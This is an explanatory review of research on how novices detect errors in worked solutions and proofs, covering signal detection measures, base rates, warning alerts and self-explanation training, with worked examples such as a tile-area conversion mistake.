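# Prompts and strategies that help novices detect errors in worked solutions

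## What it means to detect an error, and how detection is measured

Detecting an error in a worked solution means reading a step-by-step answer and judging whether any step is wrong. Teachers do this when they mark homework, and programmers do it when they review a colleague's code. People also do it when they ask an AI system for help with a sum or a tax question and read its working. Many of them ask because they could not have produced the answer themselves. They are novices, meaning readers who lack the training to judge the subject with confidence. Students are novices too, and much of the evidence comes from them.

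Novices often accept a worked solution that contains a mistake. Researchers in education, psychology, software engineering and medicine have tried several remedies. Some tell readers that an error exists. Others ask readers to explain each step, use a checklist, substitute the answer back into the problem, solve the problem again, or consider whether the answer is a reasonable size. Judging which remedies work first requires defining what counts as detecting an error. Researchers have used different definitions, and a remedy can appear to succeed under one and fail under another.

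### Four tasks

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, illustrate their work with a problem about a bathroom floor. The floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, each tile is six inches square, and the task is to find the area in square feet. Suppose a solution goes like this:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches and the length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
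2. The area is 60 × 120 = 7,200 square inches.
3. There are 12 inches in a foot, so the area is 7,200 ÷ 12 = 600 square feet.

The answer should be 50. A square foot is 12 inches long and 12 inches wide, so it contains 144 square inches, and 7,200 ÷ 144 = 50. The arithmetic in the wrong solution is all correct, so a reader who checks it with a calculator will get the same 60, 120, 7,200 and 600 and find no error. The mistake is the unstated assumption that a square foot contains 12 square inches.

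A reader can do four things with this solution. She can suspect that it is wrong, perhaps because 600 square feet is very big for a bathroom. She can also locate the error in step 3, explain that the conversion for lengths does not work for areas, and correct the solution. She can do some of these without the others. Someone who converts first and multiplies 5 feet by 10 feet gets the right answer without looking for the faulty step. Someone who wrongly thinks the error is in step 1 will still be scored as correct if the test asks only whether the solution is wrong.

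Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, divided error detection similarly for testing AI models. Their four tasks are to say whether the solution contains any error, name the first wrong step, name the type of error, and give the corrected answer. Choosing a type from a list replaces explaining the error, presumably because it is far easier to score. Their list has nine types, and the tile mistake belongs under "unit conversion". They had GPT-4, a language model, rewrite correct solutions to school-level problems so that each contained one error in one step. This produced 1,800 wrong solutions, and Zhou and colleagues took the planted errors for their human readers from the same collection. The model scores are old by now, but one of them shows how much performance can differ between tasks. When Li and colleagues asked LLaMA-2-7B, a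 small model from 2023, for a verdict and a correction, it labelled 87% of the wrong solutions in one half of the collection as wrong but reached the right answer for about 7%.

Researchers who study human readers mostly score the verdict, which is whether the reader correctly judges a solution right or wrong. Some also score whether the reader locates the error, and those scores are lower. Zhou and colleagues had undergraduates read ten solutions each. Those who read ordinary text gave the right verdict 73.5% of the time and named the right step 66.1% of the time. Readers are less likely to get the location right by luck. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a random guess at the step would be right 14% to 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a random guess at the verdict.

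Explanations are rarer in the data than verdicts and harder to interpret. In *Proof validation aspects and cognitive student prerequisites in undergraduate mathematics*, Sommerhoff, Ufer and Kollar (2016) asked 66 mathematics students to judge purported proofs and give their reasons. Many left the reasons blank. For one faulty proof, only a quarter of the students wrote anything, and fewer than a third of those gave the right reason. Some students described the flaw accurately but still marked the proof as correct. The researchers suspect that these students thought a similar argument could be made to work. A score based only on verdicts would count them as having missed the error, even though they had described it.

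### Detection rate, false alarms and bias

When a reader judges a set of solutions, some wrong and some correct, her detection rate is the share of the wrong solutions that she calls wrong. Her false alarm rate is the share of the correct solutions that she calls wrong. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a reader who calls every solution wrong has a detection rate of 100%.

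Signal detection theory is a standard way for psychologists to combine the two rates. *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains the basics. When the theory is applied to worked solutions, each solution arouses some amount of suspicion in the reader. Wrong solutions arouse more on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap, so some correct solutions seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. The reader objects whenever her suspicion exceeds a threshold.

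In this picture a reader can change in two ways. Wrong and correct solutions may come to look more different to her, which is an improvement in discrimination. Or her threshold may move while the solutions look just as they did before, which is a change in response bias, her general readiness to call things wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

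Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(10%) ≈ −1.28. A d′ of zero means that the reader objects to wrong and correct solutions equally often. The measure of bias, c, uses the same two ingredients:

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive c belongs to a reader who tends to let solutions pass, and a negative one to a reader who tends to object.

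Suppose a reader detects 50% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct solutions. After an intervention she detects 70% of errors, but her false alarm rate rises to 25%. Her d′ was 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 and is now 0.52 + 0.67, or about 1.20, so she is no better at telling right from wrong and, if anything, slightly worse. She catches more errors because her bias has shifted from c = 0.64 to c = 0.08. If she had reached 70% with her false alarm rate still at 10%, d′ would have risen to about 1.81. Alerting readers that an error exists may shift their bias rather than improve their discrimination, and nobody could tell which had happened from detection rates alone.

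A study of error detection needs to include correct solutions. All 1,800 items in the collection that Li and colleagues built contain an error. In one half of the collection, LLaMA-2-7B labelled 54% of the solutions as wrong when asked only whether there was an error, and 91% when also asked to name the step where it occurred. Without results on correct solutions, we can't tell whether the longer request improved detection or just made the model more likely to label any solution wrong.

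The students in the study by Sommerhoff and colleagues did see a correct proof, and 18% of them rejected it. They also saw three faulty proofs of the same statement, and their success depended enormously on the kind of fault:

- 86% rejected a proof that merely argued from examples.
- 45% rejected one with a false step. Its imaginary author claimed that a³ + 3a² + 2a is divisible by 3 because the coefficients 1, 3 and 2 add up to a multiple of 3. (They do add up to one. As with the tiles, the sum is right and the rule behind it is not.)
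- 23% rejected one whose overall logical structure was wrong.

Pooling the students gives d′ values of about 2.0, 0.8 and 0.2. These values are rough because they rest on one proof of each kind, but they suggest that a reader's detection rate depends on the kind of error. A remedy that looks useless for one kind might help considerably with another.

In small studies, a reader may raise no false alarms. Her false-alarm rate is then zero, z(0) is minus infinity, and d′ has no usable value. Researchers therefore adjust the counts slightly. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a neuroscience paper, uses a common fix that adds half a response to each count and one trial to each total. When each reader sees very few correct solutions, d′ depends heavily on this adjustment.

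### Why the base rate matters

The base rate is the share of the solutions a reader meets that are wrong. It does not affect d′, but it largely determines what proportion of a given reader's objections are justified. Suppose the invented reader checks 100 solutions, 5 of which are wrong. Before the intervention, she catches 2.5 of the errors on average and raises 9.5 false alarms, so about one in five of her objections is justified. Afterwards, she catches 3.5 errors and raises about 24 false alarms, so the proportion falls to about one in eight.

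The same two readers look quite different if the pile contains more errors:

| Wrong solutions in 100 | Reader | Errors caught | False alarms | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | before | 2.5 | 9.5 | 88 |
| 5 | after | 3.5 | 23.75 | 74.75 |
| 50 | before | 25 | 5 | 70 |
| 50 | after | 35 | 12.5 | 72.5 |
| 90 | before | 45 | 1 | 54 |
| 90 | after | 63 | 2.5 | 70.5 |

When 5 of the 100 solutions are wrong, her share of right verdicts falls by 13 percentage points, and when 90 are wrong, it rises by more than 16. Nothing about her changes between the rows, so a researcher who reports only the percentage of right verdicts could get either result by choosing how many wrong solutions to include.

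The study by Zhou and colleagues resembles the bottom rows of the table, because nine of the ten solutions each participant saw were wrong. A participant who pressed "incorrect" ten times without reading would have given 90% right verdicts, above every group's average, including the 85.6% of the group with the best-performing display. Because each participant saw only one correct solution, an individual's false alarm rate could only be 0% or 100%. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced set would have needed 18 questions, which they thought was too many for people to stay attentive. That is a reasonable trade-off, and the participants' location scores show that they were not just pressing a button. But errors may well be rare for someone using AI, as in the top rows of the table.

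A shift in bias can still be useful. If a missed error could hurt someone and a false alarm takes a minute to recheck, 14 false alarms might be acceptable for one extra error caught. But this is a different benefit from better judgement, and it requires the reader to spend time rechecking correct work.

### Why novices miss errors

Novices miss errors partly because they know less. Someone who has never thought about square feet will not object to the 12. But novices also read differently, and Inglis and Alcock measured how in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*. They recruited 18 first-year mathematics undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University in England and showed each of them six short purported proofs on a screen with infrared cameras hidden beneath it. The readers sat alone and took as long as they liked, then marked each proof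 as valid or invalid and rated their certainty.

Three of the proofs contained clear mistakes, and all 12 mathematicians rejected all three. The undergraduates, who had taken two semesters of proof-based calculus and algebra, rejected them in 26 of 54 verdicts, a detection rate of 48%. The other three proofs were contestable, and the mathematicians split almost evenly over them, so the study has no agreed set of correct proofs for calculating a false-alarm rate. The undergraduates rejected the contestable proofs in 28 of 54 verdicts, slightly more often than the clearly faulty ones, so there is little sign that they could tell the two kinds apart.

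Haste does not explain the difference between undergraduates and mathematicians, because their total reading times did not differ significantly. Undergraduates spent 55% of their viewing time on formulas and mathematicians 45%. Both groups looked at the formulas for about as long (370 seconds against 349, over all six proofs), but the mathematicians spent longer on the surrounding words, which carry most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved between lines more often, 78.8 times per proof against 53.3, and most of the extra movement was back and forth between neighbouring lines.

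Inglis and Alcock interpreted looking back and forth between lines as a search for warrants, the often unstated reasons why one line follows from another. To test this, they counted how often readers of one faulty proof went from a line to the one before it and back again. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times at places where the step needed a warrant than at places where it did not. For undergraduates the difference was 5.0. Six places in the proof needed a warrant and only two did not, so some of the difference between the groups may come from mathematicians moving between lines more in general. But undergraduates also looked back more where a warrant was needed, so they may have sensed that one was missing and worked less hard to supply it.

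In the tile problem, a reader who looks only at 7,200 ÷ 12 = 600 sees a true equation. To catch the mistake, she has to go back a line, notice that the 7,200 is in *square* inches, and ask what justifies dividing it by 12.

Asking experts how they check work is an unreliable way to decide what to teach novices. In earlier interviews, mathematicians had said that they skim a proof for its structure before reading it in detail. Eye-movement recordings did not show this skimming; on average, half of the mathematicians' reading time had passed before they first looked at the last line. One said afterwards that she usually scans ahead, but she had not done so in her recording. Even the habits that the recordings show may not transfer to novices. The proofs were short, the readers came from one university, and, as Inglis and Alcock point out, the experts' strategies may depend on knowledge that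 novices do not have. For example, a novice can learn to look back from step 3 to step 2 and still not know that a square foot holds 144 square inches.

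## Experiments that tell readers an error exists

The simplest way to help a reader who accepts solutions too readily is to tell her that a solution may be wrong. An alert, meaning any statement that an error exists or may exist, takes a few seconds to read and teaches no mathematics. Alerts should therefore help a lot if novices miss errors because they never think to look, but very little if novices lack the knowledge to recognise them.

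### What different alerts leave the reader to do

Alerts differ in how much of the task they leave to the reader. The earlier tile solution, for example, divides 7,200 square inches by 12 to get 600 square feet.

- "There may be errors" removes the presumption that the writer got it right, and gives the reader permission to object. She still has to decide whether anything is wrong, find it and explain it.
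- "There is an error" settles the verdict. A reader who has checked the arithmetic and found it sound now knows that she hasn't finished, whereas after the weaker alert she could reasonably have stopped.
- "There are three errors" would also tell the reader of a longer solution when to stop looking, so she would not give up after finding one.
- "The error is in step 3" removes the search. She still has to see that 12 is the wrong number, which is the part that depends most on knowing about areas.

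The stronger alerts can only be used when someone knows they are true. A teacher can plant three errors and announce them, but nobody can honestly say more about an unchecked AI answer than that it may contain errors. The stronger alerts also complicate scoring. If researchers attach "there is an error" only to wrong solutions, they cannot count false alarms, so the fair test is whether readers locate the error.

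An alert can also name the kind of error. Markman and Gorin (1981), in *Children's ability to adjust their standards for evaluating comprehension*, read essays to 144 children aged 8 and 10. The essays contained either false statements or inconsistencies, and the children had to say which essays had problems. One group heard only that some essays had problems. A second heard that some statements would be false, and a third that some essays would be inconsistent, both with examples. The specific alerts raised detection and shifted which problems the children found. A reader told to check the arithmetic might likewise check it well but overlook the units. Because the specific alerts came with examples, the improvement may be due as much to learning what such problems look like as to the warning.

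### Warned readers still miss contradictions

Most experiments that alert readers to an error use prose with a planted contradiction instead of a worked solution. They come from research on comprehension monitoring, which is how readers keep track of whether they understand a text. *Realizing that you don't understand* (Markman, 1979) found that even 12-year-olds accepted many essays that contradicted themselves. To notice a contradiction, Markman argued, a child has to store both statements, draw any inferences that connect them, and compare the results while holding them in mind. She concluded that children in the third to sixth grades could do these things but did not do them unprompted. In later experiments in the paper, she warned children that a problem existed so that they would evaluate the essays more carefully, and had them repeat sentences so that they had both halves of the contradiction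 in mind at once. A warning can prompt readers to compare statements, but it doesn't supply inferences they are unable to draw.

College students might gain more, since they can draw the inferences. *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing* (Baker and Anderson, 1981) directly compared alerted and unalerted readers. In the experiment, 90 undergraduates at the University of Illinois read history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time. In some passages, a single changed word created a contradiction. One paragraph stated that all the industries of early Moslem society were privately owned, then attributed the textile industry's wealth to government ownership. Half of the students first read that some paragraphs contained inconsistent information, that they should evaluate each one carefully, and that questions about the conflicts would follow.

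The alert made no difference on any measure, including time spent on the passages, how often students looked back and how many contradictions they noticed. Baker and Anderson suspect that all the students were already reading carefully because they expected a test. The reading times fit this explanation. Students spent an average of 9.2 seconds on the textile sentence and its counterparts when those sentences contradicted the one before, and 6.3 seconds when the passage was consistent. Baker and Anderson pooled the two groups and give no separate detection rates, so a small benefit remains possible. An alert might also help more when people are reading casually, as many do with an AI's answer.

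Afterwards Baker and Anderson told all the students that some passages had contained inconsistencies. They showed them the five-sentence paragraphs again and asked for the number of the inconsistent sentence, or 6 if there was none. The students picked the right sentence for 66% of the contradictions involving a paragraph's main point and 62% of those involving a detail. They also picked a sentence in 32% of the paragraphs with no inconsistency.

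In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) warned readers more fully, with very uneven results. They told 94 psychology students that each text "could contain one or more contradictions" and asked them to search for these. An experimenter first went through a practice text aloud and pointed out two examples. In the test texts, the contradiction was always between the last two sentences. The students had to give the numbers of both sentences and explain the conflict.

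Detection ranged from 89% down to 38%, depending on the text's length and phrasing. Some students read a single paragraph, and others read the same paragraph after two introductory ones. In one phrasing, a sentence about polls that showed "frequent fluctuations in candidate preference" was followed by one that referred to "this stability" in voters' opinions. A reader who sees "this" looks back for the stability and finds the opposite. In the harder phrasing, the last sentence concluded that feelings of confusion were "thus stabilizing political opinions", which a reader can add to what she knows without looking back.

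| Phrasing of the contradiction | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Refers back ("this stability") | 89% | 64% |
| New conclusion ("thus stabilizing") | 68% | 38% |

Every student had the same alert, so these figures don't show how much the alert contributed, but they do show that its usefulness varies. In the hardest condition, 24 of 47 students missed the contradiction and still rated their understanding of the text at 3 or 4 out of 4. Worked solutions can be long and mostly present each line as a new conclusion, so they may resemble the hardest condition more than the easiest. Telling readers which part to look at would presumably help most in the hardest condition.

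People can miss an error in a single sentence even after a warning. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and many people still fall for such questions after being warned that some contain a false premise. The usual explanation is that people check only whether each word roughly fits. Moses, like Noah, is a leading figure in the early books of the Bible, and far fewer people are fooled when the question names someone who obviously doesn't belong there. A reader could pass over the 12 in the tile solution in the same way, because there are 12 inches in a foot.

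### Noticing an error and mentioning it

Some readers who appear to miss an error may have noticed it and kept quiet. Winograd and Johnston (1980), in *Comprehension Monitoring and the Error Detection Paradigm*, asked 20 sixth graders to act as consultants on four paragraphs supposedly written by other children. Each paragraph contained one sentence that did not belong. If a child did not comment on that sentence while reading, the experimenter asked increasingly pointed questions, from "Any comments?" to "Are there any sentences that don't fit?"

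The children mentioned the odd sentence unprompted in 41% of cases. They mentioned it in another 31% when asked the first four questions, the last of which was "Did everything make sense?" None of these questions indicated that anything was wrong. In the 22 remaining cases, they mentioned it in 5 when asked the bluntest question.

Winograd and Johnston could not tell whether the questions led children to detect errors or to admit to having detected them. A child may worry that calling a text unintelligible reflects badly on her own reading. Novices studying a worked solution are in a similar position, because a step that doesn't follow feels much the same to them as a step they don't understand. A weak alert may help partly by making it acceptable to say that a step doesn't follow.

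### Eight students and four proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, used mathematical arguments and recorded each reader's verdict several times. Their eight students, four of them mathematics majors and four preparing to teach the subject in secondary schools, were a month into a course on writing proofs. The theorem was that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3, for any positive integer n. Students in an earlier year had written all four arguments for a take-home test:

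- One was full of errors. It split the problem into odd and even cases, which have nothing to do with multiples of 3, used the letter n for two different numbers in one equation, and never justified its conclusion.
- One was a correct proof. It showed that if n is not a multiple of 3, then n² isn't either.
- One had a gap. It wrote n² = 3x, rewrote this as nn = 3x, and announced that 3 divides n. Filling the gap would mean proving the whole theorem.
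- One proved the converse. It assumed near the start that n = 3m and deduced that n² is a multiple of 3, which is true but is a different theorem.

The interviewer, who also taught the course, first asked students individually to try proving the theorem. Students then read the four arguments one at a time, thinking aloud, and said whether each was a proof and where they saw any problem. The instructions amounted to a "there may be errors" alert. Students could answer "unsure" on this first reading. They then reread all four arguments together and could change their answers, but at the end they had to decide whether each was a proof.

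Selden and Selden recorded verdicts at the start and end of each reading. Of the 32 verdicts (eight students, four arguments), 46% were right at first, then 56%, 72% and finally 81%. Separating the correct proof from the faulty arguments makes the change easier to interpret:

| Point in the interview | Faulty arguments rejected (of 24) | Faulty arguments accepted | Unsure about faulty arguments | Correct proof accepted (of 8) |
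|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reading, start | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| First reading, end | 12 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Second reading, start | 16 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Second reading, end | 18 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

The detection rate rose from 42% to 75%. The students seem to have become better at telling correct proofs from flawed ones, not just more suspicious, since more suspicion should have led some to reject the correct proof too. One student rejected it at the end of the first reading, but all eight accepted it by the end of the interview. This evidence comes from only eight students and one correct proof.

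Most of the improvement came from students who had been unsure. Students accepted faulty arguments 8 times at first and 6 times at the end. Selden and Selden's comparison of the initial 46% with guessing is a little harsh, because nine of the 32 verdicts were "unsure" and so could not count as right. Of the 23 firm verdicts, 15 were right, or 65%. If the students had decided the other nine by coin toss, they would have averaged about 61% right overall. Disallowing "unsure" could therefore account for some of the rise to 81%, but probably not all of it. Only two "unsure" answers were left by the start of the second reading, before that option was removed.

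Several other things changed during the interview. The students had more time, which alone seems a weak explanation because one of them spent 15 minutes on the error-filled argument and then decided that it was a proof apart from a slip of notation. They also saw more arguments, so on the second reading they could compare the faulty ones with a correct one. The interviewer also taught them about proofs. When one student objected to an algebraic slip, the interviewer suggested correcting it and asking whether the result was a proof, which showed her that small slips don't decide the question. Another student learned that a writer can't use one letter for two numbers in the same proof.

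The questions themselves may have mattered most. One student, called KC in the paper, read the argument for the converse aloud and said she thought it was a proof. The interviewer asked what she meant by comparing it to an earlier one, then whether it was good enough now, then whether she had finished. KC tried substituting something back in, stopped, and sat silently for 30 seconds before saying she didn't think it was a proof. When the interviewer asked where the m had come from, she traced it to the line where the argument started from the wrong assumption.

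The interviewer never told KC or the other students whether any of the four arguments was a proof. But a teacher who keeps asking questions after a student has answered may convey doubt, and this teacher knew the right answers and was, according to the paper, "genuinely surprised" by one of KC's remarks. Students could have picked up on such cues, accepting the correct proof when the teacher seemed content and reconsidering the other arguments when she did not. An interviewer who didn't know which arguments were faulty would have removed this possibility, and a control group that reread the arguments alone would have shown how much the questions added. Selden and Selden had neither, and they were not trying to improve the students' judgement. They credit the improvement largely to reflection encouraged by the interviewer's questions.

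The students' descriptions of how they checked arguments were a poor guide to how well they did it. They said they went step by step and made sure everything was supported, which Selden and Selden thought sounded competent. In practice they mostly caught local faults, such as bad notation, and relied on whether an argument made sense to them. One student called the argument for the converse the easiest to understand and judged it a proof. Only two students pointed out that it proved the converse, and they were the same two who had proved the theorem themselves at the start.

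### Better judgement or more objections

A follow-up by Baker and Anderson gives the clearest example of readers who reject more sound text without finding more errors. To check their scoring, they gave the history paragraphs on paper to 36 undergraduates at another university and told them that some paragraphs contained an inconsistent fact. The students had to circle the number of the faulty sentence, underline the words at fault and explain the problem. They found 74% of the contradictions in main points and 61% of those in details, about the same overall as the earlier group, who had read the paragraphs on a computer. But they passed only 27% of the sound paragraphs, compared with 68% for the earlier group.

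The two groups came from different universities, so the comparison is rough. Baker and Anderson suggest that having to write explanations made the second group read more carefully and apply a stricter standard. If so, the extra strictness produced almost nothing but false alarms. When students found no contradiction inside a paragraph, many compared it with what they already believed, and some objected that Moslem society had no serfs or poor peasants.

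In a similar study, *Individual variation in undergraduate student metacognitive monitoring and error detection* (Dauer, Behrendt and colleagues, 2024), 50 biology undergraduates lay in a brain scanner and judged 36 diagrams of processes such as the carbon cycle. They had up to 30 seconds per diagram to answer an on-screen prompt with "error" or "no error". On average they caught 13.1 of the 22 flawed diagrams and passed 10.3 of the 14 sound ones. Their detection rate was therefore 60% and their false alarm rate 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.9 for the group.

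Afterwards the students circled the errors they had seen. In one correct diagram, 29 of them circled an arrow that showed plants absorbing oxygen. Plants do absorb oxygen when they respire, but many students remember only that they release it. Every student had the same prompt, so the study can't isolate the effect of an alert. It does suggest that a more suspicious novice would compare the solution with her own beliefs and, where those are wrong, object to a correct step.

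Teaching people which oddities are harmless is one way to prevent false alarms. In *Something's different*, Mason, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried this with a virtual LEGO model based on a military cargo bag. In their first experiment, 85 participants watched 14 short videos. Ten showed errors, such as a missing strap, and four showed harmless differences, such as a battery box in another colour. One group heard only what each feature was and whether it was an error, while the other group also heard why. For example, a missing battery box means that nobody can track the bag, but a box in a different colour only shows who made it. Everyone then judged 24 photographs, of which ten showed errors, ten a correct bag and four harmless differences.

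Both groups did nearly perfectly on the errors and the correct bags, but they differed on the harmless differences. The group without reasons called more than half of these pictures errors, which is worse than chance, even though they had been told explicitly in the videos that these features were not errors. The group that heard the reasons made fewer such false alarms. A second experiment, with 98 participants and a new bag, gave the same result. The advantage also carried over, though more weakly, to another bag for which nobody heard any reasons.

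The reasons improved discrimination, since detection stayed level while false alarms fell. But Mason and colleagues tested people on photographs of the same errors they had studied, and detection was so high that it had little room to rise. They also did not vary whether participants expected errors. Applying the result to worked solutions takes some guesswork, though harmless differences are common there too. For example, converting the tile dimensions to feet before multiplying is correct but looks unusual to someone who learned to multiply first. Three of the students Selden and Selden interviewed questioned the odd and even cases in the error-filled argument, which were peculiar but broke no rule of logic. Alerting such readers prompts them to look for something wrong but doesn't explain what counts as wrong.

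### When most alerts are false

Errors were common in these experiments. Three of the four arguments in the proof study were faulty, as were 22 of the 36 biology diagrams and nine of the ten solutions that Zhou and colleagues showed each reader. By contrast, someone who reads a reliable source under a standing warning that it may contain errors repeatedly checks and finds nothing.

Research on visual search suggests that she will get worse at catching the errors that do occur. In these experiments, people look for a target in a cluttered picture, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. They miss a much larger share of the targets when only one or two pictures in a hundred contain one than when half do. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It occurs partly because people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and partly because they come to need stronger evidence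 before they report a target, a shift in response bias.

Such a shift can raise overall accuracy, which may be why people drift into it. The invented reader from the previous section detected 50% of errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct solutions. If her threshold rises by half a standard deviation while her d′ stays at 1.28, her detection rate falls to about 31% and her false alarm rate to about 4%. If 5 solutions in 100 are wrong, her share of right verdicts rises from 88% to about 93%. She has less rechecking to do, but she now misses more than two-thirds of the errors. A permanent alert would do little to bring her threshold back down, because it accompanies every solution and so gives her no reason to suspect one more than another.

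None of the reading experiments described here varied how often errors occurred, so they can't show whether the low-prevalence effect extends to worked solutions. The effect could be weaker there because a solution has a fixed number of steps and a reader can decide to check every one, whereas someone searching a cluttered picture has no obvious stopping point. It could also be stronger, because checking a step takes more effort than glancing at part of a picture, so a reader who expects to find nothing saves more effort by skimming. A direct test would give two groups the same alert and the same few wrong solutions, but mix in many correct solutions for one group and few for the other.

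## Training studies of self-explanation and practice on wrong solutions

An alert gives a reader a reason to look for errors but no method for finding them. Teachers have tried to supply a method in two ways. They ask students to work out why each step follows from what came before, which psychologists call self-explanation. They also give students wrong solutions to criticise and correct, hoping the practice will carry over to other solutions. Researchers who tested these approaches have usually measured whether students understand more or solve more problems afterwards. Students can improve in both without getting better at catching errors in someone else's work.

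### Looking for the reason behind each step

Suppose that a reader of the wrong tile solution stops at each operation and asks herself why it is there.

1. Why multiply 10 by 6? Because there are 10 tiles across, each six inches wide.
2. Why multiply 60 by 120? Because the area of a rectangle is its width times its length.
3. Why divide by 12? Because there are 12 inches in a foot.

The third answer is true, and the solution's author gave the same reason. She can see that it doesn't justify the division only if she asks whether the 12 also applies to the square inches from step 2. If she knows that a square foot holds 144 square inches, or thinks to draw one and count 12 rows of 12, she finds that nothing justifies the division. When she can't find a reason, she learns that there may be an error and where it would be. A feeling that 600 square feet is too big for a bathroom wouldn't show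 her where to look. The mathematicians whose eye movements Inglis and Alcock recorded seemed to search for reasons in much the same way.

Looking for reasons can backfire when the reader doesn't know how square units convert. She accepts dividing by 12 because she has known that number since childhood and can easily explain it. If the author had correctly divided by 144, the reader might have objected because she could find no reason for such an unfamiliar number. When she can't find a reason for a step, she may be unable to tell whether the step is wrong or she doesn't know enough to justify it.

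Readers who assume that a solution is right also invent reasons for it, looking until they find a justification. They may settle on one that is plausible but false, such as "if dividing by 12 turns inches into feet, it must turn square inches into square feet." *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) describes a study by Ainsworth and Burcham in which students explained a biology text to themselves. Students who produced more false explanations understood the text less well.

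A reader who notices that a reason is missing still has to treat the gap as a problem with the solution. Hodds and colleagues also cite a study by Weber in which some mathematics students didn't seem to think it was their job to resolve their confusion about an argument, and some accepted arguments in which they had found a logical flaw.

### A short lesson in reading proofs

Hodds and colleagues suspected that undergraduates miss errors in proofs because they read superficially, and that most could follow the logic if they tried. If so, a short lesson in reading might help a lot. Their lesson took 15 to 20 minutes of individual study. After each line of a proof, students had to pick out the main ideas and explain the line using earlier lines or things they already knew. If the line contradicted what they had thought, they also had to consider any questions this raised. Before moving on,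 they checked whether they understood the ideas in the line, why the writer had used them and how they connected to the rest of the proof.

The lesson also covered what doesn't count as an explanation. *Self-Explanation Training for Mathematics Students*, a Loughborough University booklet by the same researchers, illustrates this with a proof that three even numbers cannot add up to an odd one. The proof writes the numbers as 2k, 2l and 2p, so their sum is 2(k + l + p). A reader who thinks "OK, I understand that 2(k + l + p) is an even integer" is only monitoring her own understanding. If she rewords "even integers" as "even whole numbers", she is paraphrasing. An explanation adds a reason, in this case that k + l + p is a whole number and twice a whole number is even. By this standard, a reader of the tile solution who thinks "right, they're changing inches into feet" hasn't explained the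 step.

In the first of three experiments, Hodds and colleagues randomly assigned 76 mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough to either the lesson or a reading exercise on the history of right-angled triangles. The students then studied a proof silently and went through it again line by line, commenting aloud. Trained students made an average of 11.5 explanatory comments, compared with 5.8 for untrained students. Trained students also drew nearly twice as often (6.0 times against 3.2) on a definition, theorem or idea that the proof left unstated, which is the kind of comment that would expose the tile error.

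The students then took a comprehension test with the proof still in front of them. The trained group averaged 18.2 out of 28 points and the untrained group 14.2. Hodds and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.950, a difference of almost one standard deviation. (This d compares two groups of people and is a different quantity from d′.) The advantage remained after the researchers controlled for how long each student had studied the proof.

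The second experiment recorded eye movements while students read silently. Each student read one proof, took the lesson or read the history passage, and then read another proof. Among the 28 students with usable recordings, those who took the lesson scored 7.56 out of 10 on the second proof and the others 5.56. The lesson group's eyes also rested longer at each point, 301 milliseconds against 276, which usually indicates harder thinking. They moved between lines more often, as mathematicians do, even after the analysis allowed for reading time and how they had read the first proof.

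The third experiment took place in ordinary calculus lectures with 107 first-year students. One group spent 15 minutes on a self-explanation booklet, and the other spent the same time on a booklet about time management. Both groups then read a proof and answered ten questions on it. The self-explanation group did better (d = 0.410). Twenty days later, without repeating the lesson, they still did better on a different proof (d = 0.350).

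The benefit in the lecture was less than half as large as in the first experiment. Commenting aloud can't fully explain the difference, because students in the second experiment read silently and still gained two points out of ten. Paid volunteers working individually in a quiet room may have studied the lesson more carefully than students in a lecture hall.

### Understanding correct proofs and catching faulty ones

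All the proofs in these experiments were meant to be correct. The tests measured comprehension by having students define terms, say which lines depended on which, choose the best summary and apply the method to a similar theorem. None of the questions Hodds and colleagues published with the paper required students to find an error.

Two misprints in the published materials show how readers can understand a proof without detecting an error in it. The proof in the first experiment shows that there are infinitely many primes of a certain kind, and it begins by supposing that there are only finitely many. In the printed test, the summary marked as correct begins by supposing that there are "infinitely many". A student who spotted the wrong word still had to choose that summary to earn the mark. The other misprint is in the example proof for the third experiment, which concludes that no odd integer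 is the sum of three integers. This is false, since 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, and should say "three even integers". In the model explanation printed below the proof, the imaginary student adds "even" without comment. Readers who understand an argument may often repair an error like this without noticing it.

Hodds and colleagues see their results as consistent with the idea that students miss logical errors because they don't read thoroughly. Trained students supplied more of the unstated reasons and looked back and forth more, which gives some grounds for expecting them to detect errors better. But the lesson's questions are about why a line is there and whether the reader understands it, not whether the line is true. Trained students also made fewer comments such as "How is this true?" This suggests that they had resolved their doubts about a correct proof, but with a faulty proof such a comment could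 be the first step towards finding the error. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many false explanations they gave, so the lesson may do little to stop readers inventing reasons.

Having to explain their judgments also doesn't necessarily help students tell errors from correct material. In Baker and Anderson's study, students who had to write out their objections mainly raised more false alarms. To find out how the proof lesson affects error detection, researchers would have to ask trained and untrained students to judge a mix of valid and invalid proofs.

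### Self-explanation in other subjects

The wider research on self-explanation covers many subjects but leaves the same gap. In 2018 Bisra and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies, and Bisra (2020) includes a version of it in the thesis *Inducing self-explanation*. It compares learners who were prompted to explain material to themselves with learners who were not. Across 69 comparisons from 64 research reports, involving 5,917 people, the prompted learners did better by an average of g = 0.55, where g, like d, is a difference in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner would outscore about 71% of the unprompted ones.

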